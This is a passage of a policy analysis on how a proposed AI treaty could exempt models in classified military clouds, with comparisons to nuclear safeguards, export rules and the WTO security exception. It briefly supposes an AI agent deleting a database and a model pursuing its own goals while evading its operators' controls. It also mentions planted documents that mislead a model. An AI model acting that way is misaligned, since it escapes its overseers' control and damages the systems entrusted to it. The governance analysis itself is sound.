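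Uppsala University (2026) observes that a model built for logistics or surveillance can be re-tasked for targeting, possibly without any change to the weights. *Mind the Gap* (2024) criticizes policies that rely on computing thresholds or on limiting the release of weights, partly because they don't stop personal data from being used for military surveillance and targeting.

Treaty duties can attach to a training run, the weights, an instance or a use, and existing proposals include examples of all four. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets detailed rules for training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which AI safety institutes or other public bodies would help audit powerful models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists rules that states might want to verify, including several on how operators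 run a model. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for regulation of lethal autonomous weapons that use modern AI. It defines these weapons by their behavior.

| The duty attaches to | Example of a proposed duty | Source | Can an environment boundary lift it coherently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run | Report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the computing power | Scher and colleagues | No. Training normally happens before there is an instance to exempt. |
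| The weights | Evaluate and red-team (deliberately attack) every model above a computing threshold | *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Not while any copy runs outside. If none does, lifting the duty exempts a whole model. |
| The instance | Filter some inputs and check outputs when a model runs at large scale | Baker and colleagues | Yes. Two instances can follow different rules even if their weights match. |
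| The use | Follow special rules for AI-powered lethal autonomous weapons | *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* | It could, but the rules would lose much of their purpose. |

#### Training and weights

Fine-tuning inside a classified cloud complicates the first row. Scher and colleagues' draft gives the agreement's technical staff supervised access to the training data for any run above the reporting threshold, including fine-tuning. Their notes list classified data among the contents that staff must not disclose. A defense ministry would probably resist that access more than a limit on computing power. Drafters could keep the limit for training inside an accredited environment and drop the access requirement, but checking what went into the model would then be harder.

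The duty to protect against theft also applies to the weights. *International Agreements on AI Safety* would require security audits of developers whose models exceed the threshold. A thief needs only one copy, so the duty is of little use unless it covers every copy. It can still apply inside a Secret cloud without letting foreign auditors in. Accreditation is already fair evidence that the copy inside is hard to steal, so the treaty could accept it as compliance, and auditors could concentrate on the developer's own servers.

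#### Instances and uses

Monitoring, accident reports and inspections are mostly the duties of whoever operates an instance of a model, so the treaty can exempt an instance in an accredited classified cloud from them and still apply them to the civilian copy. There are two complications.

The chip monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to catch prohibited training, even though it looks like a duty on the operator. If accredited data centers were exempt from it, a government could train a forbidden model in one without other states noticing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspections and tracking of chips may be much harder if AI data centers are part of military installations, because sensitive information could leak. It suggests keeping the two apart, but the boundary would reward a state for putting AI behind military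 security.

Accident reports can matter to people outside the exempt cloud. Suppose an AI agent in a Secret cloud deletes a database after misreading a common instruction. If the fault lies in the weights, an insurer's agent running the same model could make the same mistake, and an exemption from reporting would deprive the insurer of a warning. The treaty could ask exempt operators for a short report that names the model and the fault but not the mission. Such a report would still reveal which model the military was using, although companies often announce this themselves.

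A ban on a use normally applies wherever the use takes place. If a treaty banned AI from launching nuclear weapons, exempting Secret environments would exempt the systems the ban was meant to cover. States may prefer to leave such rules to a separate process. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025, and that the UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. If an AI treaty did ban a military use, its drafters would have to state that the exemption did not apply to that ban.

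### One model in two deployments

GPT-5.2 illustrates which duties the boundary would lift in practice. This example assumes that the four duties in the table were in force when OpenAI began training the model, along with duties on operators to report accidents and admit inspectors. It leaves out Scher and colleagues' proposed training cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would probably have prohibited the model. By their figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model.

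The United States must report the training run before it starts, regardless of who will buy the model. During development, evaluators test the unfinished model at agreed intervals, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends, with partial or full access to its inner workings. Their findings apply to every faithful copy, including copies made later.

Once the model is in service, an insurance firm uses an instance in Microsoft's ordinary cloud, where the operator has to filter certain requests, report serious accidents and let inspectors examine its records. Military planners use the same model in Microsoft's Secret cloud. There, the companies and the government decide on the filters, accidents stay secret unless the treaty requires the short report, and there are no inspections. The rules on autonomous weapons apply to either customer if it connects the model to a weapon.

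So the exemption removes the duties that would expose how the planners use the model, and keeps the ones that concern how OpenAI made it. The critic is right that a military gets no relief from the tests, but wrong to call the relief it does get very little, because a military has much more to lose from an inspector reading its prompts than from a published score on a test of the model's hacking skills.

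Publishing the score carries some risk. If evaluators publish a finding that a certain kind of misleading document reliably fools GPT-5.2, a rival could plant such documents where military analysts are likely to collect them. Keeping the finding secret would give only partial protection, because the rival could buy access to the commercial model and look for the same weakness. Evaluators with access to the model's inner workings might find flaws that an ordinary customer would miss, so there is a case for publishing less detail about those flaws.

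### When a model fails its test

A test applies to a model's weights, but its consequences may apply to only some of the instances running them. One of the rules that Baker and colleagues list is that a state halts further development or large-scale deployment of a model while its security risks are unmanageable. Halting development affects the training run, whereas halting deployment affects instances, so the boundary could in principle let the exempt instances continue. In that case, the insurer would lose access to GPT-5.2 while the planners kept using the same weights.

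Whether it makes sense to close the public instances but let the military keep its own depends on why the model failed. If it could teach a novice to make a nerve agent, the danger comes mainly from public access. The military planners have clearances, and some may already know more about nerve agents than the model does, so closing the public instances removes most of the risk. Many states would still dislike a rule that let armies keep a model judged too dangerous for everyone else. They might accept it because governments already keep many other dangerous things from the public.

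If the model failed because it pursued goals of its own and evaded its operators' controls, its users' clearances would give little protection. Even on a closed network, the planners might give the model access to more dangerous systems than an insurer would. Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governance must cover both its training and its use. The treaty should halt the exempt instances of such a model too.

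The drafters could therefore write two kinds of halt. One would shut down civilian instances when the danger is misuse by the public, and the other would shut down every instance when the danger comes from the model itself. Evaluators would have to decide which kind applied, and a government that relied on the model would have a strong interest in their decision.

### Secret use first, public release later

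GPT-5.2 was deployed commercially before it was deployed for classified use, but a government could also get a model first. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and, for the next year, sells it only to agencies that use it in a Top Secret cloud. The following January, the developer starts selling the same weights to businesses.

If the treaty requires tests only before a model goes on public sale, the developer has no duty to test it during the first year. Other governments know from the training report that a large run took place, but they learn nothing about what it produced. The weights become subject to testing on release, when the agencies may already have a year of classified records about the model's mistakes. Outside evaluators have to start without those records, and the government has a reason to hope they find nothing alarming, because it already depends on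 the model.

The gap closes if the duty to test begins when training ends, or earlier. If evaluators tested the model at intervals during development, they would examine it before any customer had it, and the order of the two deployments would hardly matter. The developer would still have to report new fine-tuning, since agencies could spend the year adapting the model. Businesses might buy the original version while the one on the classified cloud had become a different model that no outside evaluator had tested.

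No public record shows a leading model spending a year in classified use before its release, but the US government has begun to get models early. The White House's June 2026 order on testing hacking skills, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, limits use during the 30 days of early access, so the access is presumably for assessment, not missions. The order also states that it does not authorize a mandatory license for new models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by August a top official wanted the National Security Agency to have access to "all" AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests.

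Officials have also influenced which customers get a new model first. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity*, reported that OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the administration. OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks and objected to making such a process permanent. Anthropic had taken Mythos 5 offline after an order blocked foreign nationals from using it, and it got permission to restore the model for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. These deployments were not classified, so the boundary would not have exempted them. But they show that a government can keep a finished model from the public, and a treaty might give it another reason to do so.

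### Keeping the weights under the treaty

The drafters can deal with both the dilemma and the year-long gap by adding two sentences to the rule:

> Duties that concern a model's training or its weights apply in every environment, from the start of training. The exemption lifts only duties that concern the operation of an exempt instance.

With this addition, a developer can't free a civilian product by supplying a copy to the military, because the weights are never exempt. The military still gets relief from monitoring, accident reports and inspections. The addition also covers models that run only on classified networks, so their developers would have to test them like any others. That is a small concession for shared models, since the developer has to test the weights anyway, but it is a large one for secret models, and some military powers may refuse to make it.

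A government may also refuse to disclose tests of a model it relies on, because an enemy could learn from the results where the model is weak or what secret work it is good at. The US order of June 2026 provides for sharing the results of classified tests with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers may get little insight into how the government evaluates their models. If the company that built a model can't see its test results, foreign governments are unlikely to see them.

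When military and civilian systems share weights, evaluators can get around this refusal by testing the civilian copy, which requires nothing from the military. A classified test by the government doesn't prevent someone else from running an unclassified one. The government might object to publishing the results, but it would be hard to justify keeping businesses and their customers ignorant of a danger in a product they use.

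A model that runs only inside the classified cloud is harder to check, because there is no copy outside to test. One possible answer is to limit what is disclosed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that could check claims about how developers built a model, and suggests installing them even in data centers for military projects. Such a data center could be fully air-gapped, with only a minimal, verifiable statement of compliance leaving it. Other governments might learn that a model had passed an agreed test without learning its score, purpose or name.

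The technology for this is not ready. Baker and colleagues think six methods could eventually give states confidence in each other's compliance, but that people could probably get around the ones based on chips and other devices until research advances substantially. The methods are for computing that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months, so they suit a large training run much better than a few instances in a Secret cloud. A device can report only on the data center where it is installed. Until such methods work, other states would have to rely largely on the government's word, or on their own spies, to know whether it had met its duty to test a secret model.

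### A line that leaks in both directions

Some of the concern about shared technology comes from the defense side. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Cheverton (2025) argues that the boundaries of military exemptions are "porous" at best when a technology is inherently dual-use. Cheverton, who spent 15 years at the UK defense ministry, worries that civilian rules will affect armed forces despite their exemptions. The AI company PrimerAI sponsored the paper, which may have influenced its attention to suppliers' costs, but the mechanism it describes doesn't depend on the sponsor.

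Cheverton identifies three ways civilian rules could affect military work. They can shape the market and so determine which products armed forces can buy. Courts can interpret them in ways that limit military work outside combat, for example on domestic counterterrorism. And compliance can add cost or security risk to military projects. Her examples include public registers of AI models, which could leave out models made specially for defense but still list the commercial models they were built on. That could help an enemy who got access to the register.

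Cheverton warns that rules on general-purpose AI could affect the tools available to defense users "even if those use cases are themselves technically exempt". For example, if a treaty made developers remove detailed virology from their training data, the commercial model that army doctors used in a Secret cloud would lack that knowledge too, and exempting their instance would not restore it.

That result is welcome to someone who wants the treaty to reduce dangerous capabilities. The repaired rule relies on it, since duties on the weights are supposed to reach every copy. A drafter therefore shouldn't promise a military that the boundary will shield it from civilian rules. At most, the boundary can keep the military's use of a model private.

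Uppsala University's example of a logistics model re-tasked for targeting describes a leak in the opposite direction, from civilian products into military work. The boundary does nothing to prevent this and may make it less visible, because duties on a model's operation stop applying once the model enters a classified cloud. Only duties on training and weights would still apply.

How much civilian rules affect military work also depends on the kind of rules in the treaty. Cheverton finds that most countries prefer to regulate AI by sector or by use, while China concentrates more on algorithms. A treaty consisting mainly of rules for particular uses, such as hiring or lending, would scarcely affect a military planner. The voluntary code of conduct that the G7 group of wealthy democracies adopted in 2023 is close to the other extreme, since it addresses only developers of general-purpose AI.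 If a treaty copied that approach, nearly all its duties would fall on the companies that make the models, and a boundary that exempts only instances would remove few of them.

Cheverton advises defense officials to take part in writing civilian rules and to use civilian technical standards and safety tools where they can. A military that disliked the result could pay for separate weights, by heavily tuning a commercial model or commissioning its own. Strict duties on commercial training would make this more attractive, and more military models would then exist only inside the boundary, where outsiders would find them hardest to test. But using separate weights would delay the military's access to new models, and the Defense Department's 30-day target is meant to prevent such delays. As long as commercial models keep improving quickly, most militaries will probably accept some civilian influence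 to get them.

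## Lines drawn by place in nuclear and export-control law

Nuclear law has faced a similar problem for more than half a century, because the same enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a submarine or, if enriched enough, a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bans most of its members from having nuclear weapons. Those members must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody diverts material from peaceful work to weapons. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

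Safeguards apply to peaceful nuclear work, so an agreement with the IAEA needs a way to set military work apart. The United States and India use lists of facilities. Australia is negotiating an exemption for the fuel in its future submarines.

### The American list of eligible facilities

The NPT does not require the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers to accept safeguards. The United States, one of the five, volunteered to accept them in a 1977 agreement (IAEA document INFCIRC/288). It wanted to show other countries that safeguards would not put their nuclear plants at an economic disadvantage to American ones, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (*U.S.–IAEA Safeguards Agreement*).

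The agreement, in a copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, excludes facilities "associated with activities with direct national security significance". The United States decides which facilities those are. It gives the IAEA a list of the others and can add or remove entries "as it deems appropriate". The IAEA then selects only a few of the listed facilities for safeguards. The list had about 300 entries in 2017.

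Material can leave safeguards in two ways. The United States can give notice and ship it from a selected facility to an unlisted one, and safeguards stop when the material leaves. It can also take the whole facility off the list. It must normally tell the IAEA in advance the date of removal and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside, but in exceptional circumstances it can skip the advance notice. Inspectors therefore check only that material under safeguards has not left by some other route, not whether the United States makes weapons.

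The purpose of the inspections was commercial fairness, and a list drawn up by the inspected state can serve that purpose well enough if it includes the commercial plants. Critics could still object that inspections do little to constrain a state that can end them whenever it likes, and that the IAEA has better uses for its money. The agreement's preamble seems to address the second objection by calling for the agency to spend no more than the purpose requires.

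The environment boundary is much like this list, because each government would decide which data centers to accredit and other states could not overrule it. If the treaty's duties are mainly about product safety, that may be tolerable because, as with the list, competing companies would still face the same rules. The draft rule is weaker in one respect, because a government could accredit a data center without telling anyone, whereas the United States has to report how much nuclear material it is taking out of a selected facility. Drafters could easily add a duty to give notice.

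### India's separation plan

India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, so for decades most suppliers refused to sell it reactors or fuel. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek exceptions for India from US law and international guidelines. The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, wrote that nuclear cooperation with India would reverse almost 30 years of US nonproliferation policy. In return for the exceptions, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards.

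Bush wanted a credible and defensible separation plan, but India itself chose which reactors to put under safeguards. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, calls the choice "solely an Indian determination". India offered 14 of the 22 thermal power reactors it was running or building, including four already under safeguards. This would raise the share of its thermal reactor capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65% by 2014. India excluded the other eight, along with two fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes.

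India's plan left a facility off the civilian list if it stood in a larger "hub of strategic significance", even if the facility did not normally do strategic work. According to the plan, the weapons program grew out of the power program and was still "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". Much military AI similarly grew out of commercial models. The plan also treats a reactor's connection to the electricity grid as irrelevant, so serving the public did not make a reactor civilian.

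Facilities declared civilian were not always inspected. India declared nine research institutes civilian, including a mathematics institute and the Tata Memorial Centre, a cancer hospital, but described all nine as irrelevant to safeguards. Such a list can therefore be long without opening many facilities to inspection. A state could likewise pad a declaration under an AI treaty with data centers that have hardly any AI chips.

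India has less freedom than the United States to withdraw facilities from safeguards. It promised to keep its civilian facilities under safeguards "in perpetuity", though it reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped. The safeguards agreement entered into force in May 2009, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009). India adds a facility by notifying the agency, and has done so several times since.

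An AI treaty could adopt this one-way rule by requiring hardware declared civilian to stay civilian. This would burden governments less than it does with reactors, which run for decades, because AI chips become outdated within a few years. A government that needed more computing power for secret work would have to buy new chips.

India's civilian reactors and weapons program drew on the same scarce domestic uranium, so critics of the nuclear deal with India argued that imported fuel for the reactors would free more of that uranium for weapons. Similarly, an army that moves its routine paperwork to a commercial cloud could free time on its accredited chips for secret work.

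### Submarine fuel and AUKUS

States without nuclear weapons have much stricter agreements, modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). These agreements cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities, not just material in facilities the state chooses to list. Paragraph 14 exempts military uses that the NPT does not ban, which in practice means propulsion for ships and submarines.

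To use the exception, a state must tell the IAEA about the activity and promise not to use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are suspended. The state and the agency then make an arrangement that suspends safeguards "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity". The arrangement identifies the period or circumstances as far as possible, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. The agency has to agree to the procedures and reporting, but it has no say over the military activity and no right to classified knowledge of it.

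The draft AI rule also exempts an instance "while, and only while" it runs in an accredited environment, but it has no equivalent of the promise, the negotiated arrangement or the report of quantities.

Australia may become the first state to use paragraph 14. Under AUKUS, a security partnership announced in 2021, the United Kingdom and the United States are helping it acquire eight nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. The partners' agreement allows them to transfer nuclear material to Australia only after Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia was still negotiating one in September 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). The finished arrangement will go to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves unclear whether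 the Board could reject it.

In *Why the AUKUS Submarine Deal Is Bad for Nonproliferation*, Acton (2021) expects no misuse by Australia but worries about the precedent. A state that wanted a bomb could claim to need fuel for submarines, take uranium out of safeguards and point to Australia when others objected. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors. Acton thinks many governments would be reluctant to punish Iran for using an exception that Washington had encouraged an ally to use.

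One objection circulated by the IAEA to its members cites 4 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 nuclear explosive devices. China has pressed for all member states to discuss how paragraph 14 should work. The AUKUS partners reply that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion, and that a state has the right to negotiate its safeguards with the agency in confidence.

By contrast, Carlson (2021), in *IAEA Safeguards, the Naval “Loophole” and the AUKUS Proposal*, considers the alarm overstated because nuclear submarines are too complex and expensive for all but a few states. In *Nuclear Naval Propulsion and the Application of IAEA Safeguards*, a summary of an event held by the Vienna think tank VCDNP, he also argues that only the fuel's actual use in the submarine is exempt, and that enrichment, fuel fabrication, storage, transport and disposal must stay under full safeguards.

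So far Carlson seems right that few states will want the exception, but Australia is not alone. The Board's agenda for November 2026 had separate items on naval propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется в Вене в среду* (2026), a Russian news agency report. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that South Korea wants to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s. South Korea plans to use uranium enriched to less than 20%, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

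Carlson's argument about cost does not apply to AI. A submarine program takes decades and billions of dollars, whereas the US Defense Department aims to deploy new models within 30 days. Many states could afford a Secret cloud, so the parties to an AI treaty would have to expect frequent use of its exemption and could not handle each case through a special negotiation.

An AI treaty could still set conditions for its exemption in advance. Acton proposes nine for naval fuel, including no finding of a safeguards violation for 50 years and a promise not to enrich uranium. Australia did not meet them all when he wrote, though he thought it could. An AI treaty might reserve its exemption for states that had reported their training runs and had no recent violations. A speaker at the VCDNP event suggested testing an arrangement by changing the names of the countries in it and seeing whether one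 was still happy with it. US negotiators could ask whether they would accept China exempting its own classified clouds on the same terms.

### Subtraction works for uranium

The IAEA can tolerate gaps like these partly because it can measure what remains under safeguards. Its most basic method is material accounting, which works much like a shop's stocktaking. For each defined area of a plant, inspectors calculate:

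> material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − stock found by measurement

Suppose a state declares 100 kg of enriched uranium, then withdraws 20 kg for a submarine. If nothing else arrives or leaves, 80 kg should remain, and inspectors can check that without seeing the submarine. If they measure only 75 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for, and unless measurement error can explain the gap, somebody may have diverted it.

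The same subtraction fails for weights, because making a copy leaves the original in place. It would work for chips:

| | Enriched uranium | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 100 kg | 1 file | 10,000 |
| Moved to exempt military use | 20 kg | 1 copy | 2,000 |
| Left under the treaty | 80 kg | 1 file | 8,000 |

Checking a developer's inventory would not alert an inspector to a diverted model, because a developer that secretly gave a copy to an army, or lost one to a thief, would still have its own file. Counting every copy would not help much, because operators start and stop instances all day and anyone with access to a file can make another. Returns are also hard to verify. A government that hands back a drive with a model on it may have kept a duplicate, whereas uranium returned from military use is no longer in a submarine.

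#### Counting chips and computing capacity

A chip, like a kilogram of uranium, can be in only one place at a time. Chips can have serial numbers, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. US Impact Level 6 requires dedicated hardware, so the chips in a Secret cloud are separate from others and could be counted. At Level 5, where the separation rules are unsettled, it would be harder to determine which chips were exempt.

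Chips differ in speed, so a useful account would convert them into a common unit of computing capacity. It would also need to record broken and scrapped chips, with some proof of destruction. Otherwise, chips reported as broken could end up in a secret data center.

The count would limit what the exempt chips could do, though it would not show which model they were running or for whom. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training can use perhaps 40% of that. If the 2,000 exempt chips in the example were all H100s, they could perform about 7 × 10^22 operations a day and reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling Scher and colleagues propose for training runs, in about two weeks. A hundred H100s would need more than nine months.

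A treaty could therefore cap the computing capacity that each state may exempt. Under a low cap, a military could still run many instances of a model, but prohibited training would take too long to be attractive. The cap would need regular revision because better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. It would also limit legitimate military use, so a government that expected its whole army to rely on AI agents might reject it.

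Electricity is a cruder measure, but it is easier to estimate from outside, since large power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. With servers and cooling included, 2,000 H100s draw nearly 3 megawatts. That would stand out at a small site, but at a 100-megawatt data center it could be mistaken for an ordinary fluctuation.

Paragraph 14 already requires a state to report the quantity and composition of its exempt nuclear material. Governments might object that reporting even the total number and type of exempt chips reveals too much about their military strength, but it would reveal about as much as the nuclear report does. Neither report has to identify the missions.

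### Letting inspectors see part of a site

Inspectors have to verify the declared number of chips, and some of those chips will be close to secret work. Arms control agreements handle such sites through managed access, in which the host hides sensitive things but lets inspectors see enough to answer their question.

Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to examine plant design information that it regards as particularly sensitive on the state's premises, instead of taking the documents away. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency wider access, goes further by letting a state arrange managed access to protect sensitive information, provided that inspectors can still do what they need to check for undeclared nuclear material.

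The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed list of techniques for protecting sensitive information during inspections. The list is in its rules for challenge inspections, which a member can demand at short notice if it suspects another of cheating. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings rather than visit them all. If one of ten similar rooms contains undeclared equipment, inspectors who choose three at random have a 30% chance of entering it, and repeated visits improve the odds. These rules have had little testing against an unwilling host, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

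Inspectors at a data center could apply the same techniques. The operator would turn off screens and cover cable labels, and the inspectors would count the racks and check a random sample of serial numbers. A government might not allow this inside a classified data center. The United States, for example, accepted an Additional Protocol but excluded activities of direct national security significance.

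Managed access would be less useful for finding out what the chips had been doing. The IAEA already takes environmental samples at places linked to Australia's submarine program, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). Such samples can work because nuclear processing leaves particles on surfaces that laboratories can identify long afterwards. Running a model leaves no such particles, and the evidence is in logs and memory, which the operator can erase and which a military would most want to keep from inspectors.

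### Encrypted data in a foreign cloud

US export law already draws one line based on a technical setting, which is how well data is encrypted. Sending controlled technology abroad, such as the design of an advanced machine tool, normally counts as an export and may require a license. Since 2016, under the Commerce Department's export regulations (15 CFR 734.18), sending data that is encrypted well enough has not counted as an export, even if the data is stored on a server in another country.

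The data has to meet four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and no third party, such as the cloud company, gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the data in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

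If a developer's weights were controlled technology, this rule would let the developer keep an encrypted backup in a German data center without this counting as an export. If the developer gave someone in Germany the decryption key, knowing that this would release the weights, it would need the same kind of authorization as it would to send the weights themselves.

The rule fits storage much better than use. Running the model in Germany would ordinarily require the chips there to decrypt the weights, so the exclusion would no longer clearly apply. Some newer chips keep data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the processor, and the regulation does not specifically address them. Whether the exclusion covers a file can therefore depend on what the operator does with it, even if the file never leaves the building.

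The regulation accepts any method at least as effective as the named standard, which shows that lawmakers can attach legal consequences to a technical condition without tying the law to one technology. An AI treaty could describe a closed network in the same way. Encryption is a good test for export control because the law aims to keep technology from the wrong people, and people without the key can't read it. But accreditation fits a military exemption less well, because some classified work is not military.

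The export rule is also easier to enforce than a treaty would be. The exporter decides whether its encryption qualifies, and the US government can investigate and punish an exporter that decides wrongly. No higher authority could do the same to a government that wrongly exempted its own data center.

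## Who certifies the boundary and who could check it

Under the environment boundary, the government that accredits a data center also benefits from the exemption for it. Lawyers call an exemption self-judging if the state that benefits from it decides when it applies. The draft rule does not make a state's decision final, but the exemption depends on accreditation, which only that state can grant.

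### The security exception in trade law

Governments have argued for decades about a similar clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Article XXI(b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

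The words "which it considers" might apply only to whether the action is necessary, or also to what the member's essential interests are. On the widest reading, the member also decides whether there is an emergency, and nobody can review that decision.

Russia blocked or rerouted goods crossing its territory from Ukraine to Central Asia, and relied on the widest reading when Ukraine complained to the WTO. The United States, a third party in the case, also thought that the panel could make no findings. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the three-member panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three situations are there to limit a member's discretion, and would be pointless if the member alone decided whether they existed. It also cited an American negotiator's 1947 warning that an exception for any measure related to security "would permit anything under the sun".

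The panel still left part of the decision to Russia:

1. The panel itself decided whether there was an emergency. UN resolutions and foreign sanctions against Russia helped to show that there was.
2. Russia could define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they were real. Because the emergency involved armed conflict, a vague description was enough.
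3. The restrictions had to be a plausible way of protecting those interests.
4. If they were plausible, Russia alone could decide whether they were necessary.

Russia won, because limiting traffic across a border affected by armed conflict is a plausible security measure. It was the first time a WTO panel had interpreted the exception, according to a case note.

An AI treaty could divide the decisions in a similar way. An arbitrator can check whether the hardware is dedicated, the network is closed and an official has approved it for Secret information. The state would decide which of its work needed a Secret cloud, but the arbitrator could reject an implausible claim, such as that a model that processes housing benefits needs one. The panel's example of bad faith was a member that relabels ordinary trade interests as essential security interests. A government that accredited a commercial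 AI service to exempt it from inspections would be doing much the same.

Evidence would be harder to get than it was in the Russian case, because what runs in a classified cloud is not public. Another part of Article XXI lets members withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. Russia described the emergency largely through a "hypothetical question", but the panel could fill in the rest because the conflict was public.

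A powerful state may also ignore a ruling it dislikes. Later panels also rejected the self-judging reading, but WTO members had adopted only the report in the Russian case when the Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade, reviewed the cases. In December 2022 a panel ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminum, and the United States rejected the decision as "flawed", according to the South China Morning Post. In January 2023 it appealed that ruling and another on origin labels, according to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023). The appeals are stuck because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body.

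In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to agree that a panel would only note that a member had invoked the security exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) compares this with a softer proposal from December 2024. Under the earlier proposal, no one would rule on the security claim, but a member that lost trade because of it could seek a "rebalancing" of benefits.

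Rebalancing could work in an AI treaty without a ruling on secret facts. If one state exempted far more computing capacity than the others had expected, they could suspend some of their own duties toward it. But they would probably suspend reports and inspections, so states would know less about each other's AI, a side effect that a tariff dispute doesn't have.

Recent diplomacy on military AI gives little reason to expect the largest powers to accept outside review. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding declaration that included sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The United States and China did not sign it.

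### Can a state keep accrediting more?

A state that judges its own exemption could widen it by accrediting more data centers, without amending the treaty. US classified-cloud capacity is already growing for ordinary reasons. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud built with AWS for Secret data and Restricted Data, a US category that includes nuclear weapon designs. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reported the same day that AWS was opening a Secret cloud to industry and offering US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that cleared defense contractors can now build and test software there. If L were set at Secret, each of these projects would have widened the exemption.

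In November 2025 Amazon announced a much larger expansion, an investment of up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government. It would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across the company's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction starting in 2026. For comparison, the largest AI data center in the research group Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had about 1.04 gigawatts in November 2026.

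Amazon did not say how it would split the new capacity among the regions. GovCloud is for unclassified work and meets the requirements of Impact Levels 4 and 5, according to AWS, so an exemption that starts at Secret would leave GovCloud's share under the treaty. The newly exempt capacity could be a small part of the 1.3 gigawatts or most of it.

#### How many chips 1.3 gigawatts supports

The number of chips depends on four assumptions:

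- All the power goes to AI servers and their buildings. Some will go to conventional supercomputers, so the estimate is on the high side.
- Amazon's figure may describe the computing equipment alone or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that an Amazon facility's peak power is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment.
- If Amazon uses Trainium2, its own AI chip, each chip needs about 0.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. This comes from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which describes a site in Indiana that ran about 500,000 of these chips on 398 megawatts.
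- If Amazon buys Nvidia's GB200 systems, each chip draws up to 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the rest of the server and by 1.14 for other computing equipment, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts.

| | 1.3 GW is computing equipment alone | 1.3 GW is the whole facility |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 1,300 MW | 1,300 / 1.2 = 1,083 MW |
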